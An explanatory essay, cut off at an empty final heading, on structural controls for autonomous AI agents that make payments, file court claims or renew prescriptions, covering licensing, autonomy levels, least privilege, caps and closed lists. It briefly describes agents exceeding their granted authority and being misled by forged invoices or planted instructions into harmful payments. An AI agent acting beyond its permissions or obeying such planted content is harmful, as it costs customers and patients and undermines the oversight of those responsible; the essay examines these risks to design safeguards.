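# Whether structural controls can prevent harm by autonomous AI agents in finance, law and medicine

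## From AI that advises to AI that acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, without a person choosing each step. The tools are ordinary software, such as an email account, a bank's payment interface, a court's online filing system, or the network that carries prescriptions from clinics to pharmacies. A model, today usually a large language model, reads what the tools return and produces the next instruction for them. An assistive AI tool may contain the same model, but its output has no effect until a person acts on it.

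Banks, law firms and clinics first adopted assistive tools to summarise files and draft documents. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Some of these are consequential actions, meaning actions that change something outside the system, such as payments, trades, court filings or prescriptions. A person can discard a wrong summary, but a wrong payment has usually left the account by the time somebody notices. Anyone who must approve an agent, or judge another person's approval, therefore has to ask a question that rarely arose with assistive tools: can limits built around the system prevent harm, or does everything depend on the system behaving well?

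### One request, two systems

A company might owe a supplier £1,800. With an assistive tool, a clerk forwards the invoice, the software matches it to the purchase order and drafts a payment, and the clerk checks the account number against the one on file before releasing the money. An agent has access to the inbox, the ledger and the payment interface. When instructed to pay this month's suppliers, it opens the invoice, matches it to the purchase order, picks a date and submits the payment to the bank. Nobody reviews the payment before it is released, so nobody has that last chance to notice a forged invoice carrying a fraudster's account number.

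Now suppose the company never pays, and the supplier goes to a solicitor. An assistive tool drafts a demand letter. The solicitor asks the client whether the customer has complained about the goods, corrects the sum and sends the letter. If no money arrives, the solicitor and the client make a separate decision about whether a lawsuit is worth the fee. An agent instead sends a reminder, waits, sends the formal demand, waits again, completes the claim form and files it with the court. Nobody has decided to threaten this particular customer or to sue. Suing is the more serious step because filing a claim starts deadlines and costs for both sides. A law firm could keep control of that step by having a solicitor approve each claim, while letting the agent send reminders freely.

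In medicine, a comparable routine request is to renew a blood pressure drug. An assistive tool collects the patient's recent readings, blood tests and a list of other medicines and drafts a renewal for the physician, who signs it or asks the patient to come in. An agent questions the patient, compares the answers with the record and sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a physician deciding whether to sign it. A pharmacist still reviews the prescription, but may not have the blood test that would show whether the patient's kidneys are failing. Several common blood pressure drugs call for that test.

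In each of these cases, the model's work up to the last step may be identical. According to Mills, the regulatory significance of such a system depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where in the process human approval comes. Human approval here means a person's decision to allow a particular action before it takes effect. The comparison slightly overstates human control over the assistive tool, since a clerk who releases a payment without looking at it has only formally approved it.

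### Levels of autonomy

The human decision can also disappear by degrees. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
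- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

Much of what Feng and colleagues place at level 1 is an assistive tool under the definition above. They mainly argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A developer can require even a very capable model to consult the user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only operate a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An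 approver can therefore control how often a person intervenes independently of what the system can access.

The level alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and ties more rigorous governance to the higher ones. That is a sensible default, but a level 5 agent that can pay only three named suppliers up to £100 each is arguably safer than a level 4 agent that has access to the whole account and whose approver is tired. Feng and colleagues also concede that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks.

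### Structural control and trained behaviour

A company that wants to cap its AI agent's payments at £2,000 each can write the limit into the agent's instructions, which a well-trained model will usually follow. This relies on trained behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do because of its training and instructions. Alternatively, the company can have its bank refuse any larger payment made with the agent's credentials. This is a structural control, a limit in the software or institution around a model that is designed to hold whatever the model does. Structural controls can also be built from office rules and logins, as when a law firm gives only its solicitors the password to the court's filing system.

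To see how the written limit differs from the bank's refusal, suppose that a mistake, a misleading document or a planted instruction leads the model to produce the worst request its tools will accept. The written limit has already failed, but the bank's refusal still protects the money, provided that the agent has no other route to it.

Regulators have several reasons not to rely on trained behaviour alone. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, included three of them in the list of agent risks in its 2026 oversight report (FINRA, 2025).

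The first risk is autonomy, because agents may act without human validation and approval. Training makes good behaviour likely but not certain. When an assistive tool lapses, a person has a chance to catch the mistake, but an agent that acts without approval removes that chance. The second risk is scope and authority. FINRA warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended" authority. This covers an agent that exceeds its permission, and also a permission wider than the user meant to give, as when someone asks an agent to settle one account and gives it credentials for all of them. Even a rare lapse could then affect any of those accounts. The third risk is poor auditability. Long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace or explain, so a firm may be unable to establish why a bad payment happened or, after a thousand good ones, whether the next will be good for the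 same reasons.

FINRA's list also includes the mishandling of sensitive data, the limited domain knowledge of general-purpose agents, and familiar faults of generative AI such as bias and hallucination (false output presented as fact). Another item is badly designed reward functions, the signals used to score a model's results in training. More training might be proposed as a remedy for the other risks, but here the training itself causes the fault. Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, adds in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. Mills notes that products, customers and fraud patterns change, so a model that passed its tests at deployment may perform differently a year later.

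FINRA's list gives reasons for caution but no failure rates, and its report creates no new legal requirements. Trained behaviour still matters, because the quality of each choice within the limits depends on the model. A spending cap, for example, cannot detect whether the goods arrived.

FINRA's next edition, published in December 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the suggested safeguards include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage that adopted the last of these would have no payment agent. Its system could prepare the payment to the supplier, but a person would have to release it.

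### What "sufficient" can mean

Most firms that want an agent want it to do more than prepare work, so they have to show that their controls are sufficient. "Sufficient" has at least three meanings, and a control can be sufficient in one sense but not in another.

A control prevents harm in the strictest sense if it makes a named harm impossible. This impossibility standard covers only the harms that somebody thought to write down. The professional standard is less strict and requires that harm occur no more often than when a competent professional does the same work. Applying it requires knowing how often competent professionals err, which few organisations have measured carefully. The third, the recoverable-loss standard, allows harm as long as the total stays within what the organisation can detect, reverse or compensate.

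A control can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a company restricts its agent to a closed list, a fixed list of permitted items that excludes everything else. Here the items are the bank accounts of 200 known suppliers. As long as nobody can tamper with the list, the agent cannot pay a stranger's account, so it cannot pay the forged invoice described earlier. The control meets the impossibility standard for that harm. But the agent can still pay a genuine invoice twice. If it makes 10,000 payments a month and duplicates one in 100, where a careful clerk would duplicate one in 500, the company has 100 duplicate payments a month instead of 20, and the control fails the professional standard. At an average of £500 each, the duplicates total £50,000. A company that checks its books every month can probably get most of that back from suppliers it deals with regularly, in which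 case the loss is recoverable.

An agent can also meet the professional standard and still cause a large loss. The expected loss is the number of actions, multiplied by the probability of an error, multiplied by the average cost of an error. Suppose that better software brings the agent's error rate down to the clerk's, one in 500. The agent now meets the professional standard, and 10,000 payments produce an expected loss of £10,000. If it makes 500,000 payments before anyone checks the accounts, the expected loss is £500,000 at the same error rate, and the company may not survive. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, was referring to this speed when she told Reuters that the new risks come primarily from the ability to do things "at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

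Losses are also harder to recover in some sectors than in others. A clinic can prevent an agent from prescribing opioids by restricting it to blood pressure drugs, but the agent could still renew the wrong tablet for a patient with failing kidneys, and a refund would not reverse the damage. Even within retail finance, Mills expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high in value or material to a customer.

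### How far deployment has gone

Most of the UK financial firms that answered a detailed official survey in 2026 had agents, but few expected to let them move money. The figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted jointly with the FCA. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The breakdown by degree of autonomy, in which a firm could appear more than once, is more informative:

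| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The headline figure overstates how many firms have let AI act, because it includes assistive tools that only support decisions. Mills similarly complains that vendors and firms now apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. The 46% is a better guide, but it also includes actions of little consequence, since the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. The 2% amounts to about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

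The same survey gives some reason to doubt that controls have kept up. A policy restrains an agent only if someone has turned it into a limit or a check. Although 94% of the firms had firmwide AI policies or principles, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic system reviews.

Worldwide, agents appear to be less common. Over half of financial firms are experimenting with them and around 21% are beyond the pilot stage, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey. In the United States, Almazora reports, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told the regulator that they use generative AI of any kind, twice the share of a year earlier. According to Ruppert, the agents that brokerages are beginning to explore include ones that execute trades. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry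 report on AI in financial services* records that its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

All of these figures describe finance, and they are of little use for judging law or medicine, where different bodies grant permission and different people bear the harm. The visible developments in those sectors are permissions for particular services. The solicitors' regulator for England and Wales has authorised law firms that deliver their services through AI, and Utah has allowed an AI system to renew certain prescriptions under a pilot. These permissions show that an AI system may lawfully take a consequential action in a given place, but not how many law firms or clinics have let one do so.

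## Who may permit an agent to act

Finance, law and medicine each reserve certain acts to licensed people or firms. An organisation that wants an agent to perform one of these acts therefore needs a licence that covers the act, either its own or somebody else's.

| Sector | Example of a reserved act | Who may lawfully perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Finance (UK) | Making payments as a service to customers | A bank or other firm with a regulator's authorisation |
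| Law (England and Wales) | Starting a court claim for a client | A solicitor or other authorised lawyer |
| Medicine (US) | Prescribing a drug | A physician or other clinician with a state licence |

A licensing rule is a structural control, but it restrains the provider, not the software. An unlicensed company can connect a model to a payment interface and let it run, and authorities respond later by prosecuting the company or ordering it to stop. The rule prevents an act only where somebody else checks for the licence. A pharmacist refuses a prescription that lacks a licensed prescriber's name, but nobody checks for a licence before a customer follows an unlicensed chatbot's investment advice.

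### Financial services in the UK

UK financial law regulates activities, whatever technology performs them. Davies, in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, gives the example of an ISA, a tax-free savings account. An AI system that explains what an ISA is only provides information. If the same system tells a customer which ISA to open, it may be giving regulated advice. If it then opens the account and moves the money, it may also be arranging an investment or providing a payment service.

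The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that build agentic AI products. A tool that only assists users can need a licence, because the activities that may need authorisation include financial promotions and financial advice, as well as payment services and credit broking (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Giving the tool the power to act adds further activities to the assessment. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, slightly oversimplifies this by placing the line at the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting.

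A product that needs no licence at launch can also come to need one later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it within regulation. The change may arrive in a routine software update, while the company, its name and its customers stay the same. A provider that took legal advice at launch would have to take it again whenever it connects the model to a new tool.

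Large language models make it harder to distinguish general information from a personal recommendation, because they tailor their answers to what they know about the user. According to Albu, the FCA acknowledges this difficulty. A developer may have intended general information, but a user who describes a pension, a mortgage and a plan to retire at 60 may get something close to a personal recommendation. Whether the provider needs a licence can then depend on what the model tends to say, so this legal control relies partly on trained behaviour. The FCA expects providers to issue clear disclaimers about the limits of such answers, which do not prevent harm by themselves, and to back them with operational safeguards.

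The FCA has told companies that they cannot avoid the requirement by describing themselves as technology providers. Who needs the licence depends on who provides the service. A bank that runs a payment agent for its customers acts under its existing authorisation, and it stays responsible even if another company built the model. A technology company that offers the same agent directly to consumers may need its own authorisation. A manufacturer that lets an agent pay its suppliers generally needs none, just as it needs none to employ a clerk. The licensing requirement therefore does not cover every consequential action, and it would not catch the forged invoice in the earlier example.

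The FCA expects licensed firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks follow and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. It has not given them a list of forbidden actions. The Consumer Duty, an existing set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, also requires them to avoid foreseeable harm. Firms must work out how customers authorise transactions and whether those customers understand how much authority they have handed over. Business Quarter reports that, in separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers they can require approval for each transaction or let an agent work within preset limits.

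The FCA has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. This may matter more than the licence, because a bank that recognises and refuses such an instruction stops the payment before any money moves, whoever built the agent and wherever the builder is based. But the bank must first know that it is dealing with an agent, and firms have not yet settled how to establish that.

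The FCA shares oversight of these products with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators, and the four work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers, but it creates no joint licence. A single shopping agent could therefore raise questions of payments, data protection and competition law for three different regulators.

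On 16 November the DRCF (2026) members followed the statement with a letter to ministers about what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". So some companies have been preparing launches without talking to every regulator concerned. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services, but it can act only against those it finds. Loosemore criticises the government for having published no position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf.

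It is uncertain whether the boundary of regulation is in the right place. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), Mills's review found the current framework a strong foundation and did not recommend AI-specific regulation, but it expected growing pressure on the boundary. Mills went further in a *Financial Times* interview, reported in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, and called on the government to examine whether the use of general models such as ChatGPT or Claude should come under the regulator's rules. The FCA cannot make that change alone, since Parliament sets the boundary.

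### Banks in the United States

An American bank already holds a charter and does not need a licence for each piece of software. The bank itself decides whether an agent may act, and government examiners later judge whether it decided well. How well this arrangement works therefore depends largely on what the examiners look for.

From 2011 banks had guidance on model risk management, the practice of testing, documenting and monitoring quantitative models so that bad estimates do not cause losses. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new text in a bulletin. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a statistical formula that estimates a borrower's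 chance of default, but not an AI agent that can pay out the loan.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI themselves. The guidance excludes agentic AI, which has less practical effect because the guidance is not binding. The agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and banks are still subject to their ordinary legal duties. But the exclusion removed the most obvious template for a bank's internal approval process, and the agencies offered only a plan to ask the industry for information.

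The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following a presidential order that autumn, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stronger as the potential harm from failure grows, however sophisticated the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

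The April guidance sorted systems by technology. It left out generative and agentic models, as well as simple rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. Both exclusions would probably have covered the rules-based agent in the OCC's November example. Sorting by consequence is better for anyone who has to approve an agent, because a payment costs the same whether a neural network or a ten-line script sent it.

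A bank that followed the OCC's framework would write down, before deployment and after any material change, what the agent is for, what it is not for, who may invoke it, which data and systems it can reach and what actions it can take. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists these items, along with the circumstances that may call for human review or suspension. The framework creates no enforceable requirements. An examiner can use it to ask why a bank gave an agent access to every account, but the bank breaks no rule merely by lacking a document that explains why.

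State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Examiners therefore have plenty of advice about what to ask, but banks have to prove very little before they switch on an agent.

### Law firms in England and Wales

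The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has gone further than its counterparts elsewhere by authorising law firms that deliver their services through AI. It approved Garfield.Law in spring 2025 and LawFairy in February 2026. In both cases a firm holds the licence, and the software has no legal status of its own.

Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Philip Young, the litigation lawyer who co-founded it, told the Law Gazette that the system can handle a whole small claim except the oral argument. The Solicitors Regulation Authority took eight months to approve the firm and attached conditions to the system. The system must not propose case law, an area in which language models often invent authorities, and it must get the client's approval for every step.

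These conditions protect against different errors. The ban on case law removes one well-known type of false output, provided that the firm enforces it in software rather than only instructing the model. Client approval ensures that the supplier in the earlier example cannot sue a good customer without deciding to. It protects much less against legal mistakes. A small business owner can see that a letter names the wrong customer, but will probably not notice that it claims interest at the wrong rate.

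Garfield has added safeguards of its own. According to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), Garfield combines a language model with a deterministic expert system, which follows fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same facts. The expert system has overall control, and a lawyer checks documents the language model has helped write. When Garfield was authorised, Young was checking every output personally, and admitted that this could not continue if the business grew.

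The SRA authorised an AI law firm on the condition that its AI did not act autonomously. A client must approve every letter, so the system is an assistive tool at the final step. The authorisation therefore sets no precedent for an agent that files claims by itself.

LawFairy works on immigration, including visa eligibility, sponsorship and citizenship. In Thomas's account, Sebastian Jenks, its head of commercial, says that many such cases turn on objective criteria, which the firm encodes as fixed rules. Where a case needs judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, the system organises the evidence and flags it for a person. An SRA spokesperson said that LawFairy had gone through the same authorisation as any other law firm.

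Fixed rules produce consistent results, including consistent mistakes. Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warns that a system that follows such rules may miss exceptions they do not capture. Suppose a rule disqualifies people who spent more than 180 days abroad in a year, except in cases of serious illness. A system without the exception will wrongly reject every applicant who exceeded the limit because of serious illness. Lund also doubts whether complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement.

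Firms of this kind must also satisfy the law on who may conduct litigation. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, conducting litigation includes issuing a claim and taking the formal steps that follow, and it is a crime to do so without being entitled to. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the firm pursuing an unpaid bill had left the claim to an employee who was not a solicitor. The High Court held in September 2025 that such an employee may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. But in 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed unauthorised staff to carry out the steps on a solicitor's behalf, as long as the solicitor supervises them properly and remains responsible.

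The courts were considering human employees, so it is arguable whether their reasoning applies to software. A court might treat an agent that completes and files a claim form as the solicitor's tool, or might compare it to a paralegal. Either way, a solicitor has to direct the work and answer for it, which becomes harder as the number of claims grows. A solicitor who works 1,700 hours a year and answers for 50,000 claims has about two minutes for each. Proper supervision would then have to mean testing the system and sampling its work, and the regulator would have to decide whether that is enough.

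Young already questions the value of checking every document. Young told Thomas that lawyers at Garfield so rarely change the system's work that the person reviewing it may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". That could be right, but an inattentive reviewer would also make few corrections. The SRA would need evidence of how many errors get through before it relaxed a condition on those grounds.

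### Unauthorised practice of law in the United States

No other jurisdiction had followed the SRA by April 2026, according to Thomas. Each US state has its own ban on the unauthorised practice of law, which commonly covers giving advice about a particular person's legal position and preparing legal documents for that person. People may represent themselves, and a company may generally sell them blank forms, but the ban is harder to apply when software chooses what to put in the form.

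In 2007, in *In re Reynoso*, a federal appeals court held that a company selling access to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law without authorisation under California's rules, although no human employee had advised the customer. The program selected the exemptions that a debtor should claim, decided where each piece of information belonged and supplied legal citations. That is considerably less than a modern agent would do if it drafted a claim, picked the legal grounds and filed it.

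The ban applies to sellers who serve the public directly. A licensed American lawyer may use the same agent inside a law firm, subject to the professional duty to supervise the work, and this is the easier route for most developers. Utah and Arizona offer a narrower route by allowing new types of legal provider, including some built around technology. Elsewhere, the same model with the same error rate may be lawful for a lawyer to use but unlawful to sell directly to consumers.

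### Medicine in the United States

In American medicine, permission comes from two levels of government. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold, and software can count as a device. The states decide who may practise medicine. An agent that treats patients raises both questions because it is a product that does a practitioner's work.

Federal law already distinguishes tools that assist a clinician's judgement from systems that replace it. A 2016 act exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that diagnoses or treats without such a professional cannot use this exemption. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep the human check, since they may lose the exemption if they remove it.

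In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member photographs the retinas of an adult with diabetes. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

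IDx-DR missed roughly one in eight patients who had the disease. The FDA judged the benefit sufficient in a country where, according to the agency, about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. It could judge this because the task was narrow. The device looked for one disease in one type of photograph from a defined group of patients, and each result could be compared with an expert reading. IDx-DR also takes no consequential action, since it only recommends a referral, which a person still has to arrange.

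Prescribing is different, because federal law lets the states decide which practitioners may prescribe, and the states license humans. Utah allowed its renewal pilot through a regulatory waiver, a time-limited agreement not to enforce named rules against a trial. A bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025 would create a permanent route by letting an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Either authority could therefore keep a system off the market.

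The Cicero Institute, a policy group based in Texas, has drafted a model bill for states that want to license AI providers of medical care directly. Its most contentious provision grants a licence automatically if the state has not decided on an application within 90 days. Supporters of such deadlines can fairly say that a regulator may otherwise block a new service by doing nothing, which harms patients who cannot find a doctor. But if the state has a backlog, the deadline could also license a system that the state has not finished assessing. The SRA needed eight months for a firm that collects small debts, and a state office with few specialists could easily need longer to assess a system that prescribes drugs.

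US medical organisations treat AI as a tool for physicians. The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist clinicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to Utah's pilot by warning of serious risks to patients when AI works without physician input. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 under which physicians remain responsible for their use of AI. That approach suits assistive tools, but it gives a board little basis for acting when no physician took part in the decision.

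Both organisations have expertise, but they also have interests to protect. The Association's members could lose work to a licensed AI provider, and the boards could lose authority to a new licensing office. The developers who would benefit from easier licences are no more impartial. The stronger arguments on each side concern what licensing can test.

### Licensing the system or the people

Direct licensing lets a regulator test the system that will do the work. Before granting a licence, a medical board could run the system on 100,000 past cases and count its errors by age, drug and diagnosis, a test far too large to give a new doctor. The board could also limit the licence to specific tasks, such as renewing prescriptions for 20 named drugs. Direct licensing is also more honest than having a clinician sign for thousands of decisions that nobody could have reviewed.

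Licensing an AI agent differs from licensing a person in several ways. Examiners can test a doctor on a small sample of medicine because a person who answers those questions well usually has broader competence, including some sense of when to ask for help. A model that scores higher on the same questions may still fail on an easy case outside the test. Doctors are also careful partly because they fear losing their licences, whereas suspending a model's licence deters only the company that earns money from it.

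Updates are a further problem, because a licence earned by one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave, and a company that builds its agent on another developer's model may not control when that model changes. Since 2022, federal law has partly addressed this for medical devices by letting makers seek the FDA's advance approval for a plan of specified changes. This suits a retinal test whose maker can say what will change and how it will measure the result, but is less suited to a general-purpose model, because a new version may behave differently in ways its developer did not plan.

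A regulator can stop every copy of a faulty AI system with one order withdrawing its permission to act, which no medical board could do for an error common to 10,000 doctors. But if a million patients rely on the system for their prescriptions, the order leaves them all without a prescriber on the same day, so the regulator may hesitate for longer than it should.

Licensing only people and firms avoids most of these difficulties. It needs no new institution and keeps someone with assets and a reputation to lose answerable, though it does not settle who finally pays for harm. Its weakness is that the regulator assesses the licence holder rather than the agent. An authorised bank can replace an assistant that drafts payments with an agent that sends them, without any change to its authorisation. The FCA expects the bank to understand the new system and the OCC suggests that it update its records,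 but neither has announced a rule requiring the bank to obtain fresh approval first.

For actions that are easy to reverse, a firm's licence is probably enough, because ordinary supervision can find and correct mistakes before they accumulate. Prescribing and litigation justify a second permission, which would cover one system for a defined task and be reviewed again after any material change. The firm would still need its own licence so that a regulator had someone to sanction. Schweikert's bill comes close to providing the second permission, since it requires federal and state approval of the system, but a state adopting it would still have to decide which company or clinician is responsible for each prescription.

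The wording of that second permission matters as much as its existence. The SRA told Garfield that its system must not propose case law, and an engineer can test for that. If the rule is only to have adequate controls, the engineer has to guess what the regulator meant, and the regulator finds out whether the controls were adequate after something has gone wrong.

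## Choosing the actions and limiting the agent's authority

A licence usually covers a whole activity, but actions within that activity can differ greatly in risk. The same authorisation lets a law firm send a polite reminder or start a lawsuit. An organisation with permission to use an agent still has to decide which actions to hand over and how tightly to restrict each one.

### Scoring an action

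Five questions help with the choice. In the scheme below, a higher score is a stronger reason to keep a person in control.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the action? | Fully and cheaply | Partly, or at a cost | No |
| How much can one error cost? | A trivial sum | A loss the bearer can absorb | Serious harm to health, savings or legal position |
| How soon does it take effect? | Weeks | Days | At once |
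| Who bears the harm? | The organisation using the agent | A customer or patient who agreed to it | Somebody who never agreed |
| Can software check beforehand that it is right? | Yes, against a reliable record | In part | No, it takes judgement or later events |

Speed and reversibility need separate scores because neither determines the other. A payment leaves the account at once, but an honest supplier will usually refund a mistake. The wrong drug may take weeks to damage a patient's kidneys, and the damage may be permanent. Some actions are both fast and hard to reverse. The World Economic Forum's *How Do We Regulate Payments When It’s AI Agents Spending the Money?* warns that agents' payments have immediate consequences and can be difficult to reverse. This is especially true when the money goes to a fraudster.

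Here are six actions, two from each sector:

| Action | Undo | Cost | Speed | Bearer | Check | Total | Starting decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier's £100 invoice | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Agent, within limits |
| Buy shares for a customer's pension | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Person approves each |
| Email a first payment reminder | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Agent, within limits |
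| File a court claim | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Person approves each |
| Renew an unchanged blood pressure drug | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Agent only within strict limits |
| Start a new blood pressure drug | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Person decides |

These scores are judgements, and another assessor could move several of them by a point. The court claim gets only 1 for reversibility because the claimant can drop the case, though the claimant loses the fee and may owe costs. It gets 2 for who bears the harm because a customer who never agreed to deal with an agent may overlook the papers and have a judgment entered against them.

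The totals rank the actions roughly, but they should not alone decide which ones need a person's approval. Renewing a drug scores 7 and starting one scores 8, but software can confirm that a renewal leaves the dose unchanged and that a recent kidney test was normal, whereas starting a drug takes a diagnosis. A better rule is to require a person's approval, whatever the total, when one error can do serious harm and software cannot check the action beforehand. Under this rule, the share purchase, the court claim and the new drug all need approval. The renewal can go ahead without it only if the kidney test is in the record.

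Narrowing an action can also change its score. "Buy shares for a customer" scores 8, but "move up to £50 a month into the index fund the customer has already chosen" would score 0 for cost and 0 for checking. The choice of actions and the choice of limits are therefore one decision, and an approver who signs off "payments" without stating the limits has left most of that decision unmade.

### Setting the limits

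A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers can build the limits in layers, starting with the agent's identity. It should give the agent its own credentials rather than a clerk's login. The bank can then apply limits to the agent alone, the logs will show which payments the agent made, and the company can cancel the agent's access without locking out the clerk.

Payment rules make it harder to give an agent limited authority. UK banks must generally authenticate a customer by at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that an agent cannot supply a fingerprint, and that existing exemptions offer only limited alternatives. It suggests that regulators may introduce agent credentials instead. The customer would link the agent to the account once, and the agent would then present a token that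 works only for a set time and purpose.

The next layer is least privilege, which means granting the agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that pays suppliers needs to read invoices and purchase orders and submit payments from one account, but it does not need to add suppliers or change their bank details. If it had either permission, a forged invoice could trick it into recording a fraudster's account number and then paying that account. A law firm applies the same principle when it gives its court-filing password only to its solicitors.

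Organisations often give agents more permissions than their tasks require. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checks the identity of people applying for consumer credit in the United States. The agents began with service accounts (logins meant for software) whose permissions far exceeded what any single task required. The lender's system for granting access was designed for employees with job descriptions and had no procedure for an agent with one narrow, temporary task. Nobody had misused the extra permissions, but access reviews, in which somebody must justify each permission, found some that nobody could justify.

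Guda and colleagues treat that as a failure in itself for a regulated firm. An auditor can see from a log that an agent stayed within its mandate, but the firm must also be able to show that the agent could not have exceeded it. Their evidence comes from one deployment, which they built themselves, so it does not establish how common the problem is. But the cause they identify is probably widespread, because most companies set up their access systems before they had any agents.

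Closed lists, such as the company's list of 200 supplier accounts, narrow the permissions further. In medicine, Utah's renewal pilot limits its system to a list of 192 drugs. A fraudster can get past the supplier list by copying a supplier's name if the software doesn't also compare the account number.

Caps then limit how much the agent can do with the permissions it has. In finance, they can limit the size of each payment and the number of payments the agent makes in a day. Each cap is weak without the other, because the agent could still make any number of small payments if only size were capped, or one ruinous payment if only frequency were. Outside finance, a cap might limit the number of claims a law firm's agent can file in a week, or the days' supply in each prescription.

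An expiry date ends the agent's authority unless somebody renews it. It covers the common case where a project finishes and nobody remembers to switch off the access. It also forces a person to review the limits from time to time.

All these limits work inside one organisation. A merchant or bank on the other side of a transaction cannot see them, and has only the agent's claim that a customer authorised the purchase. The customer can therefore put the limits into a mandate, a recorded grant of authority, and sign it in a way outsiders can verify.

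### How a payment mandate works

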